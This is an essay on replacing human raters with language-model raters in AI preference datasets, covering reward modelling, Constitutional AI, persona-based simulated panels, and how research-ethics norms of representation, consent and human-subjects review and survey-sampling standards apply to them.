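# Simulated raters in AI preference data and the research-ethics norms of representation and informed consent

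## How preference datasets are made and what a simulated rater replaces

A preference dataset is a collection of judgments, made by raters, about which of two or more answers from a language model is better. Developers of AI assistants train and test their models on these datasets, and since 2022 they have increasingly used another language model as the rater, sometimes having it play a person of a given age, country or faith. In one entry from PRISM, a 2024 collection of ratings by people from many countries, someone asked who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political offices change hands, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's answer.

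Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this entry as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics involved. The entry records only the rater's choice, not the reason for it. Zuma resigned in 2018, so the rater may have chosen the answer simply because it was correct, but may also have liked that it was fuller or more cautious.

Some projects collect more detailed judgments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected judgments for the chipmaker NVIDIA from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people rated each comparison on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and explained their rating in a sentence or two. The team averaged the three closest ratings. If those three were more than two points apart, it discarded the comparison, on the ground that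 the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. As a result, questions on which people really disagree tend to be removed before training.

### From one choice to a trained assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), which shares its title with the survey, breaks the training into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good example answers. Then they collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a second language model altered to output a single number as a score for an answer. Finally, they let the first model write many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After the second step, the reward model takes the raters' place and scores answers that no rater has seen.

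The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Now suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 70 prefer A. Turning the formula around gives the gap in reward that fits this result:

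$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Training a reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable across many thousands of comparisons at once.

Pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. Rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit the 70 votes exactly as well as rewards of 100.85 and 100. The same difference of 0.85 can also come from very different groups of raters. All 100 might lean mildly toward A, each choosing it seven times in ten, or 70 might always choose A while the other 30, who all come from the same region, always choose B.

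The last step can make that blindness expensive. Developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for drifting away from the model's earlier behavior. At the optimum of that objective, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\tau}$. If the model started at even odds, then $\tau = 1$ reproduces the raters' 70–30 split in the assistant's answers. With $\tau = 0.1$ the odds come to about 4,800 to 1, and the answer that 30 of 100 raters preferred practically never appears. (Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves, but the same formula sits underneath.)

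### Three kinds of simulated rater

This arithmetic is the same wherever a choice came from, so a developer can replace the human rater and keep everything else. Developers have a financial reason to do so. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the price of a human comparison at about $1.30 and that of a model-made one at one to two cents. What developers use instead of a human rater varies a lot, and the differences matter for nearly every ethical argument about the practice.

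The oldest documented large-scale simulated rater is a model that judges by a written standard. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to make the comparisons for harmlessness. The assistant under training wrote two answers to a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. The researchers then gave a second model, the feedback model, a prompt containing the conversation, a written principle and the two answers, labeled (A) and (B). The prompt ended where the letter of the better answer should come. The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to each option as the label, so a comparison might enter the dataset as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B rather than as a simple win for A. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

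Each comparison used one of 16 principles, chosen at random. Under one of them, the model had to pick the less harmful answer, the kind that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they thought a larger set of stakeholders should rework them. They combined the resulting 182,831 model-made comparisons with 135,296 human ones and trained a reward model on the mixture. They then used the reward model to guide training on a set of prompts that included nearly a million additional model-written ones.

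Later versions follow the same plan with longer instructions. The judges in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) receive the same guideline as the project's human annotators, except for the sentences about using language models and, for judges without a browser, those about searching the web. Banerjee and colleagues had one model judge every pair 32 times with the answers in random order, and took the majority vote. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair about helpfulness agreed with the majority, as did 88% of the votes on a pair of summaries. Because all 32 votes came from the same model, this agreement shows the consistency of a single rater, which Banerjee and colleagues say does not imply a match with human preferences.

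Other researchers have tried to simulate the variation among raters as well as their typical judgments. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap simulator whose stated purpose was to let researchers compare training methods before paying for human data, not to train a good assistant on the simulated labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%), but it was too consistent to simulate them well. Human raters disagree with each other and are inconsistent in their own judgments, and some training methods fail in ways that only appear under that noise. Dubois and colleagues therefore made 13 simulated annotators by varying the underlying model, the wording of the prompt, the examples in it and the number of comparisons per batch, and then flipped a quarter of all labels at random. These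 changes were meant to reproduce the statistical variability of a pool of crowdworkers, and none of the 13 annotators has an age or a nationality.

A persona gives a simulated rater a biography by adding a description of a real or invented person to the prompt, so that the model answers as that person would. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) made 1,586 personas to resemble the population of the United States. They started from census microdata, which hold the survey answers of real individuals, and had GPT-4 remove profiles that contradicted themselves. They then drew personality scores at random from known distributions, took values and quirks from a hand-made list, and had GPT-4 write the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle.

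GPT-4 wrote part of each persona and both of the answers being compared. For each contentious question, it first wrote an answer without seeing the persona, then rewrote that answer to suit the persona. Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would prefer the rewrite and labeled it as the preferred answer. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 play the persona and choose between the two answers, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. The dataset has 200 pairs for each of 1,586 personas, or 317,200 comparisons in total.

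In a human check, eighty people each received one persona's profile and chose between answers while imitating that persona. GPT-4's choices agreed substantially with theirs. This is a reasonable test of whether people and a model interpret a profile in the same way. But no participant reported their own preferences, so separate studies are needed to show whether a real person with that age, job and income would make the same choices.

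Personas differ in how closely they are based on real populations. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) had models rate the toxicity of online posts while playing characters from Persona Hub, a huge collection made by showing a language model pieces of web text and asking who would be likely to read or write them. One character is a retiree in the Auckland suburbs who has Sunday barbecues with her neighbors, but she was not drawn from a sample of New Zealanders. The 1,000 adults in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) are based on US census statistics, and *PLURAL* (2026) goes further by basing its preference data on real survey responses. A simulated rater's judgment can also be inferred from its behavior. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a model play a user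 in conversation with an assistant. If the simulated user sends a follow-up request, the previous turn counts as a failure, and if the conversation ends, it counts as a success.

A digital twin is a persona that copies one real individual, using that person's own answers, interviews or records. For example, a developer could put the transcript of a two-hour interview with a nurse in Durban into a language model's prompt and have the model choose between the two answers about the president as she would. The twin could not exist without her words, and she can read its choices and object if it gets her preferences wrong. Nobody can make that objection to a *PERSONA* profile, because each profile is partly invented.

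### How common model-made labels are

AI feedback is common, though nobody outside the companies can say how much of it goes into the leading assistants. Lambert, in a September 2026 version of the textbook, calls it a default method in this kind of training and says the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. Wang and colleagues compare nine general-purpose open datasets from 2022 to 2025, of which five use human annotators, two use GPT-4, and two mix the sources.

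In mid-2024, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 practitioners and responsible-AI experts from 14 organizations in the United States for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025). Interviewees described model-generated data and labels replacing human ones at nearly every stage of development, and the practice has hardly weakened since. Some pipelines now use no rater at all. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes preference pairs made by matching a response with a deliberately worse one, so the way each pair is built determines its label.

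Developers still use human raters. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists in 2025 even though they had the strongest models, and Lambert reports that much of the industry regards human data as a major competitive advantage. Using both human and simulated raters is probably the norm.

### What the labels are supposed to show

Whether a simulated rater can replace a person depends on what the person was meant to do. Fröhling and colleagues borrow a distinction from earlier work on annotation. In a prescriptive approach, the people in charge want one consistent label per item and discourage raters from bringing in their own views, while in a descriptive approach they want those views, including disagreements. Preference data needs a third category, because a developer can make three quite different claims about a dataset.

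The most modest is that the labels follow a written rule. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, each from a different culture and period, with a checklist for grading the answers. If one answer lists five artifacts and another lists four, the checklist settles that point, and the rater's identity should not matter. We can call this a rule label. Humans often produce rule labels too. Annotators for the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, were told to penalize any answer in the wrong language. A model can replace a human rater here if it applies the rule as reliably as a careful reader would. Someone may well object to the rule, or to who wrote it (in *Constitutional AI*, researchers at one company), but the objection would be equally valid if humans had applied the rule.

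A developer might instead claim that the labels show what some group prefers, for example that 60% of South African adults would rather have the answer with the warning than a correct name alone. This is a preference estimate, and it is right or wrong however the developer arrived at it. Here "stand in for" means "predict", and the obvious way to test the prediction is to ask South African adults.

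Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, and model-made data are the reverse. A larger sample reduces noise but not bias. If 60% of a population prefers the more cautious answer, a random sample of 1,000 people will usually land within about three points of that figure. A simulated panel that leans toward caution and puts the figure at 75% will still put it at 75% after a million labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that model-made comparisons matched or beat human ones at every budget where they tried both, but they measured success by how often another language model picked the trained model's answer over a reference answer. That is decent evidence that the labels are useful for building an assistant, though it doesn't show what any population wants.

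The most demanding claim is that the people concerned have had their say. Suppose a developer tells its South African users that they will decide whether the assistant adds such warnings, lets them debate the question, and commits to following the result. Each user who joins in personally takes part in the decision and has some power to change it. A model that forecast the vote perfectly would give an excellent estimate of the users' preferences, but to stand in for them in this third sense it would have to act for them, as a proxy does at a shareholders' meeting. It is far from obvious who could give it that authority, or whether anyone can.

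Human raters do not automatically have a say either. In the commercial trade that Lambert describes, the data buyer and the vendor agree on the instructions, and the annotators follow them. A person who is paid to apply someone else's guideline and never learns how the labels were used has supplied labor and perhaps some information about their tastes. If a model replaces that person, less is lost than the word "participation" might suggest.

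The three claims are also easy to confuse. Because *PERSONA* bases its profiles on census figures, a reader may take its labels as an estimate of what Americans prefer, or even as a way of including them. Castricato and colleagues offer it as a testbed for training methods and warn that its feedback may not match real human preferences. Once the files are public, later users can overlook that warning.

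Research involving people has long-standing ethical norms of representation, inclusion, informed consent and protection from harm. Critics of simulated raters appeal to all four. The open question is whether any of these norms shows that a simulated rater cannot stand in for the target population, the people whose preferences a dataset supposedly encodes, and in which sense. Standing in for them could mean applying a rule for them, estimating what they prefer, or giving them a say.

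## What research ethics requires, and whether raters fall under it

Much of the vocabulary that critics apply to simulated raters comes from medicine, and a good deal of it from one scandal. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in several hundred poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment long after it had become routine elsewhere. In 1974, Congress created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commission published them in 1979 in the Belmont Report, which is still the basis for the federal rules on such research.

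The commission named three principles and derived a practice from each. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are less capable. It requires informed consent, a voluntary agreement by someone who understands what the researchers are asking. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing the benefits of research relative to its harms, so researchers must weigh a study's risks against its likely benefits. Justice concerns who benefits from research and who bears its burdens, so researchers must select subjects fairly.

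Representation entered research ethics through the principle of justice, and at first it had little to do with making a sample resemble a population. The commission's historical examples all involve people whom researchers had used too much. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on public wards served as subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. At Tuskegee, rural Black men bore the whole burden of research on a disease that other groups also had. The commission therefore told reviewers to check whether researchers were picking welfare patients, minorities or people in institutions "simply because of their easy availability", or because they were easy to manipulate. A group's existing burdens can be a reason to leave it out of a study. When a study was risky and offered no treatment, the commission wanted researchers to turn to less burdened people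 first, unless the study concerned a condition specific to the burdened group.

Simulated raters do rather well by this standard, since a model that reads ten thousand disturbing answers spares a person from reading them. The commission also asked reviewers to determine whether a study needs human subjects at all, and a developer could fairly cite that instruction in favor of simulated raters. But justice also covers benefits, and if an assistant trained on simulated labels works worse for some groups than for others, those groups lose a benefit that research was supposed to give them, even though it placed no burden on them.

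### Inclusion as a condition of valid findings

By the 1990s the complaint had largely reversed, and critics objected that research left some groups out. If researchers test a sleeping pill only on men, doctors have to guess the right dose for women. In 1993 Congress ordered the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to include women in every clinical research project it supports and to include members of minority groups in such research. NIH's *Revision* (2025) of its inclusion policy reprints the key passages of the statute, which requires researchers to design clinical trials that allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects women or minority groups differently from other participants.

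NIH defines a valid analysis as an unbiased one, meaning that on average it yields the correct estimate of the difference between two groups. The analysis does not need high statistical power, so a trial with few minority participants can meet this standard if the researchers assign, assess and compare people without bias. The standard therefore allows noise but not bias, and bias is the typical fault of simulated raters, by Lambert's rule of thumb.

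Congress also addressed cost, the main reason developers use simulated raters. Cost is never an acceptable reason to exclude women or minorities from a clinical trial. In other clinical research, it may be considered only if researchers are getting the data on those groups through "other means that provide data of comparable quality". A separate provision lets NIH waive a group's inclusion in a trial when substantial scientific data show that the treatment works no differently in that group.

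These exceptions show that Congress wanted women in trials because of what researchers could learn from including them, since it relaxed the requirement where researchers already had that knowledge. Congress wasn't thinking of language models, and NIH restates the cost exception as covering studies that would duplicate data from other sources, which suggests data from real women in other studies. The law also doesn't bind most developers, because few preference datasets are NIH-funded clinical research. As an analogy, though, "comparable quality" is close to the right test for a preference estimate, and applying it requires some data from the people whose preferences are being estimated.

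The *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the World Medical Association's international code for medical research, covers both fairness and validity. It calls for under-represented groups to have appropriate access to research. The 2024 revision adds that, for vulnerable groups with distinctive health needs, researchers must weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion, since leaving a group out can worsen its disadvantages.

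NIH kept the US requirement when it rewrote its policy in 2025 to comply with an executive order on sex and gender. The rewrite mainly replaced "sex/gender" with "sex", and NIH (2025) told applicants that the policy "remains substantially unchanged". NIH studies enrolled about 11 million people in fiscal year 2025, of whom 57.8% were female. At US sites, 33.6% of participants identified as members of minority groups. NIH (2026) argues that appropriate representation makes evidence stronger and more widely applicable.

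The Food and Drug Administration changed its language more. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) that the agency's December 2025 guidance doesn't mention diversity or require companies to write diversity action plans. The agency still recommends that the patients in a trial reflect the people who will take the drug, by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The argument that representative trials produce better evidence evidently doesn't depend on the politics that often accompany it.

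Neither version of the norm gives participants control. A woman in a drug trial adds to what doctors know about the drug's effects on women, but she has no vote on whether regulators approve it. The Belmont Report mentions political representation only in passing, alongside punishment and taxation, as a subject long discussed in terms of justice. The 2024 Declaration comes closer, because it asks researchers to engage with communities before, during and after a study and to let them take part in its design, but this is still consultation, and the researchers make the decisions. The research norm of representation therefore supports demands for fair burdens and accurate preference estimates much more directly than it supports a demand that a population have a say.

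### Who counts as a human subject

US law gives raters the protections of research ethics only if they count as human subjects. The rules are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. They require an institutional review board, a committee at a university or hospital, to review research on human subjects before it begins.

Section 46.102(e) of the regulations, in *Definitions for purposes of this policy* from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator conducting research, "whether professional or student", obtains information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and uses, studies or analyzes it. A living person is also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates "identifiable private information" about them.

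"Research" here means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A university team that publishes a preference dataset so that others can learn from it clearly meets this definition. A company that collects ratings only to improve its own product arguably does not. The rules also apply only to institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow them. *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, from PRIMR, an association for people who work in research ethics, lists commercial control of data as one of three main reasons why much AI research escapes this kind of oversight. Commercial control alone probably puts many of the people who rate answers for the leading assistants outside the rules, whatever their task.

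Communication is enough to count as "interaction," so a researcher who posts a comparison online and receives a choice has interacted with the rater.

"Identifiable private information" covers information that a person can reasonably expect to stay private, when the investigator can readily tell whose it is. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) examines the ethics of hiring crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, for research on language technology. The marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk gives each worker a permanent 14-character code, which the researcher receives with the completed task. The code is tied to an account that holds the worker's name, email address and bank details, and a web search for the code has sometimes turned up the worker's product reviews. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that anyone who obtains these codes needs an initial review, whatever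 the task.

That leaves "about whom", which is where most of the disagreement lies.

### Information about a person and information from them

Kaushik, Lipton and London's *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* offers the most careful analysis of those two words. It starts with studies in which the workers are clearly subjects. In one, researchers had some crowdworkers write reading-comprehension questions from scratch and others edit suggested questions, then compared the two methods. In another, each worker wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers looked at how deception varied with age and gender. Both studies collected data about the workers and used it to draw a general conclusion.

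More commonly, a team hires crowdworkers to label text or pictures, then trains a model on the labels. The team has interacted with the workers and used information from them, but that information is about the text and pictures rather than the workers themselves. Whether this makes the workers human subjects depends on how a university reads the rule. Whittier College tells its researchers that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count as human-subjects research. At Loyola University, interacting with participants is enough for a study to count if the researchers intend to publish the data.

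Kaushik and colleagues defend the narrower reading with an argument from symmetry. They argue that whether a task counts as doing research or being studied should depend on the features of the task, not on who performs it. Researchers often label data themselves when there isn't much of it. For one annotation task they cite, one team did the work itself and a later team hired crowdworkers. The researchers and the crowdworkers did the same thing, so by this argument either both are staff or both are subjects.

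Kaushik and colleagues argue that crowdworkers who label data are best understood as extra research staff rather than research subjects. Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves. Their labels are a means of producing knowledge, like the other tools and materials that team members make for one another. If supplying useful information to a project were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every laboratory would be one. Kaushik and colleagues still think crowdworkers need protection, but they would leave it to the rules on labor and workplace safety.

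The argument is convincing when someone on the research team could have done the rater's job. But if a dataset is supposed to show what South African adults prefer, a researcher in Pittsburgh can't fill in for an absent rater, because even sincere choices would only be evidence of that researcher's own preferences. The rater's identity is a feature of this task, so the researcher and the rater are not interchangeable. Kaushik and colleagues allow for this, since their clear cases include studies in which researchers treat individuals as representative samples and use their data to learn about a population.

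They also describe a gap in the rule. Suppose one team collects text from crowdworkers, replaces their identities with anonymous numbers and publishes the result. A second team then downloads the file and studies the workers, as Geva and colleagues did when they used such files to train models that predict which worker wrote which text. Neither team may need a review, because the first did not study the workers and the second never interacted with them and holds no identifiable information. A single team that did both jobs would need one. A public preference dataset with columns for each rater's age, country and religion could fall into this gap.

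Kaushik and colleagues would add "releases" to the regulation, after "uses, studies, analyzes", so that publishing such data triggers review at the start. They concede that this would not stop a team from dividing one project into two protocols, collecting the data under the first and analyzing the workers under the second. To address this, they suggest that boards review linked studies together as a portfolio. This is difficult because machine-learning researchers often think of their questions only after they have the data.

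Shmueli and colleagues call the status of crowdworkers a gray area in some cases, although Kaushik and colleagues cite them for the view that all crowdworkers are human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues also warn that a blanket rule could have a chilling effect on universities and put them at a disadvantage to industry. The two groups disagree over how much a label reveals about the worker. A worker who classifies emotions may reveal something about their own mood or personality, and one who identifies hate speech may reveal their politics. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as low for objective labeling, where the right answer does not depend on the worker, and as medium for subjective labeling. They also give a medium rating to evaluation tasks, in which workers rate, rank or choose between texts. These tasks include preference judgments and made up 43%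 of the crowdsourced tasks they found.

Their best-known finding is that few papers using crowdworkers mention ethics review. Of 6,776 papers at three leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, 703 used crowdworkers. Only 14 of those (2%) mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it, while 122 mentioned pay. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, later looked at two general AI conferences, where about 12% and 6% of papers had collected original human data. Fewer than a quarter of those papers gave details of ethical review, consent or payment. Some teams may have gone through review without mentioning it, and if Kaushik and colleagues are right, many of these projects didn't need review, but hardly any papers included the one sentence it would take to explain why.

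Both groups expect most such studies to be exempt from full review, because the tasks are harmless and the answers are anonymous or unlikely to damage anyone. But a researcher can't grant the exemption alone, so workers benefit from having someone outside the project look at it first.

### Three rating tasks

A rater who sees the sentence "The results was surprising" and marks the verb as wrong is giving information about the sentence. Any careful reader of standard English, including the researcher, would make the same mark, so the symmetry argument applies in full. But if the team changed its question, recording how long each person took and asking whether tired people miss more errors, the same marks would be data about the raters, who could then become human subjects.

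Next, a rater uses a rubric to choose the more helpful of two answers. If the rubric is a checklist like the one for the museum exhibit, this is nearly the same as marking grammar. But most rubrics leave more to taste. Two people can follow the same instruction to prefer the clearer answer and still disagree, because one likes short answers and the other likes examples.

How a team handles such disagreements is a good clue to what it thinks it is measuring. *HelpSteer3-Preference* discarded the sharpest ones, which makes sense if every rating measures the same thing, the quality of the answer. A team that kept the disagreements and compared Brazilian raters with Korean ones would be studying the raters.

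In the hardest of the three tasks, the rater compares an assistant's two answers to a question about abortion. One opens with the case for a legal right to abortion, the other with the case against. The rater has no rubric and only says which answer they prefer, and the question is whether that preference is information about the rater.

Review boards would probably disagree about whether raters are human subjects. The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) advises that asking people for opinions on topics other than individuals does not make a project human-subjects research, but Brandeis University counts a person's opinions as information about that person. The University of Toledo's *Guidance for Human Subjects and Non-Subjects* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who questions parents about their children. The parents are the subjects if the researcher wants their opinions of the relationship,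 but the children may be the subjects if the researcher wants facts about them. SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on these rules, hasn't made this much clearer. It considered when people become human subjects of AI research, but its members could not agree even on a short background statement about AI (SACHRP, 2022).

For the abortion task, Brandeis has the better reading. If forty students complain that the cafeteria soup is salty, a team learns something about the soup. But when forty raters choose between the two answers on abortion, the team learns nothing about abortion and, without a rubric, nothing about which answer is better by any stated standard. It learns only what those forty people prefer. If it goes on to say what adults in their country prefer, it is using the forty as a sample of a population, which Kaushik and colleagues describe as a clear case.

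A rater's preference for one answer over another is a fact about the rater, even though preferring an answer is different from holding an opinion. A firm opponent of abortion could prefer the answer that opens with the other side's view because it is better written, so one choice reveals very little about anyone's politics. Fifty choices from the same person, stored with their religion and age, would reveal a good deal more.

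The regulation covers using information as well as studying it, so it can still apply to a developer that only wants to train a reward model and has no interest in any individual rater. Medical researchers are rarely interested in one patient's blood pressure for its own sake either. If the developer tells a review board that the choices measure only the quality of the answers, it can't reasonably publish the dataset as a record of what South Africans, or any other population, prefer.

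Whether a rater counts as a human subject depends partly on what the developer claims for the dataset. If it matters whose judgment the data record, the rater has a good claim to be a human subject, and replacing the rater with a model changes what the data are about. If it doesn't matter who applies the rule, the rater is closer to staff, and a model that applies it equally well can replace them without changing the finding. The worker may lose a job, but that is a question of labor rather than research ethics.

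### A rater who is not a living individual

A simulated rater is not a living individual, so it cannot be a human subject. A developer that replaces all its raters with models will usually have nothing to submit to a review board.

The exception is a simulation that draws on a real person's private data. The digital twin of the nurse in Durban is an example if her interview transcript is private and the researchers can tell that it is hers. They are then using identifiable private information about her, which makes her a human subject of the project even if nobody contacts her again. The definition also covers generating such information, so the twin's guess at her view of abortion might count too, though it is unclear whether a guess is information in the legal sense. The partly invented profiles in *PERSONA* don't raise this problem, since none of them corresponds to a living person.

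Kaushik and colleagues use "loophole" for cases in which researchers treat people exactly as before but avoid the oversight. The switch to simulated raters is different because researchers no longer do anything to a rater, so there is no rater to protect.

The practice can be wrong even where the Common Rule does not apply. The rule protects people whom researchers study. Under it, review boards should *not* count the long-range effects of applying a study's results among the risks they assess. It covers the people whose preferences a dataset supposedly encodes, and who may later have to live with the assistant, only if they also served as subjects. Similarly, a pollster who made up the answers to 1,000 questionnaires and sold them as a survey of Kenyan voters would be committing fraud, but a review board would have no reason to look at the project, because the pollster interacted with no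 living individual and used nobody's private information.

A lack of human subjects doesn't make a study unethical either. Engineers use dummies in crash tests, and nobody thinks they should use people instead. The dummies are acceptable partly because engineers have compared how they and human bodies respond to crashes, whereas the pollster has made no such comparison. A developer who offers a simulated panel as an estimate of what Kenyans prefer needs to compare the panel's responses with those of actual Kenyans.

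## What it means for a panel to resemble a population

Anyone who compares a simulated panel with actual Kenyans has to decide what should match. The usual word for a good match is "representative". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found people using it to describe a typical case, a miniature with the same proportions as the whole, a collection that covers every relevant group, and data from which one can safely generalize.

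A dataset can be representative in one of these senses but not another. If a developer recruits equal numbers of raters from every religion in Kenya, the panel covers the small religions well but is not a miniature of the country. Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for *Middletown*, their 1929 study of American life, partly because they wanted a place as representative as possible. They also wanted a town with few Black or foreign-born residents, and conceded that this was unusual for an American industrial city. When they reported how schoolchildren responded to the statement "The white race is the best race on earth", they left out the Black pupils' answers. Many readers still took the book as a portrait of the whole country.

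### A known chance of selection

Resemblance has a narrower meaning in statistics. In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that researchers study part of a population instead of counting all of it. One critic replied that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts". Critics of simulated raters now make a similar objection. Statisticians still came to accept sampling, partly because they learned to calculate how wrong a sample was likely to be.

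According to Chasalow and Levy, Jerzy Neyman made an important change in 1934 when he applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. Any single sample may differ from the population by chance. A method is representative if it gives each member of the target population a known chance of selection, because the researcher can then use the sample to estimate facts about the population. The chances need not be equal. If a survey selects rural Kenyans at twice the rate of urban ones, the analyst gives each rural answer half the weight. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US pollsters' professional body, uses the same idea in a March 2026 draft of *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*. The draft defines a probability-based sample as one whose members had "a known non-zero probability" of selection from a known frame, meaning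 a list or other source that covers the population.

For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ prefer answer A, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If about half of a sample of 1,000 people prefer A, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Researchers can calculate it without a theory of why people prefer A.

Kiaer also tried matching the sample to the population on known characteristics such as industry and region. Later statisticians hoped that a sample matched on some variables would match on others too. For example, people chosen because their left arms are of average length will probably have right arms of average length as well. Few social characteristics are as closely correlated as the lengths of a person's two arms, and the method ran into trouble in practice. Margaret Hogg, an early advocate of random sampling, argued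 that only a random sample lets a researcher reason from the characteristics they have checked to those that nobody can check.

*PERSONA* uses a form of the matching approach. Its profiles start from census data, so the panel resembles the US population in age and occupation. Whether it also resembles the population in its preferences depends on how strongly those characteristics predict preferences and how well GPT-4 has learned the connection. A researcher who matches a sample of people on known characteristics still measures the outcome in those people, whereas *PERSONA* uses GPT-4 to simulate it.

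### Reports and predictions

In the 1860s the US Department of Agriculture began relying on volunteers to estimate the crops in their area. Farmers were supposed to choose these reporters for their judgment, so a good reporter was unlike the average farmer. By the 1920s the estimates had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbors misled the reporters, and the department began asking farmers about their own farms. It then had to consider whether those farmers resembled the rest, and eventually turned to probability sampling.

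A simulated panel predicts what people would answer if someone asked them, whereas a sample consists of answers that people gave. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for AAPOR, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) write "synthetic responses" rather than the common phrase "synthetic samples" because the method involves no sampling design. Under the final code that AAPOR (2026) issued in June, AI-generated responses are likewise not "participants", and researchers should not call such data a poll or a survey.

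Prediction can still be legitimate. Pollsters use it too, for instance when they have only a handful of respondents in a small state. They fit a statistical model to the answers they have, then use census counts to project opinion in the groups they barely reached. But they write down the model's assumptions where others can criticize them, and real answers constrain the model. Rothschild and colleagues object that a language model extrapolates in ways nobody can inspect. Under AAPOR's draft, researchers may report the precision of a volunteer survey only if they describe in detail the model behind the figure and how they validated its assumptions. Researchers using a simulated panel could try to meet a similar standard, but a larger panel would not help them do so.

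### Ten thousand personas from one model

Suppose 54% of a population prefers answer A, and a panel would settle at 60% if the developer kept adding personas forever. Call these shares $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{syn}}$. The expected squared error of a panel with $n$ personas is

$$(\mu_{\text{syn}} - \mu)^2 + \frac{\mu_{\text{syn}}(1-\mu_{\text{syn}})}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With 100 personas the typical error is 7.7 points, and with 10,000 it is still 6.0. A developer who used the ordinary formula for a panel of 10,000 would report a margin of only one point.

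The formula fails because the personas' mistakes are not independent. One person in a human sample misreading the question doesn't affect whether the next one does, so such mistakes tend to cancel out. But the same model produces the answers of all ten thousand personas. If it associates Kenyans with a preference for formal English, every Kenyan persona is liable to show that preference. Adding a second model helps only if it errs in a different direction, but Rothschild and colleagues report that many studies find a liberal lean across models and countries.

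Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, express this resemblance as a number of people. They imagine that the model contains a group of real people and sends each query to one of them at random. If the group has 58 people, a developer who queries the model 10,000 times will still learn only what those 58 think.

Huang and colleagues estimate a model's effective human sample size using questions that real people have already answered. For each question, they draw simulated answers and compute a confidence interval somewhat wider than the textbook one. As they add answers, the intervals narrow until too many miss the human average. The estimate is the number of answers just before that point, corrected for the extra width. On US opinion questions, GPT-4o had the largest effective sample size of the eight models, about 58 people. On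 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how often students would answer correctly, the estimate for every model was about 20 or fewer.

A random sample of 58 people has a poor margin of error, about 13 points, but is still informative. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. The figure also depends on the set of questions as much as on the model, since the method assumes that a new question resembles the ones people have already answered.

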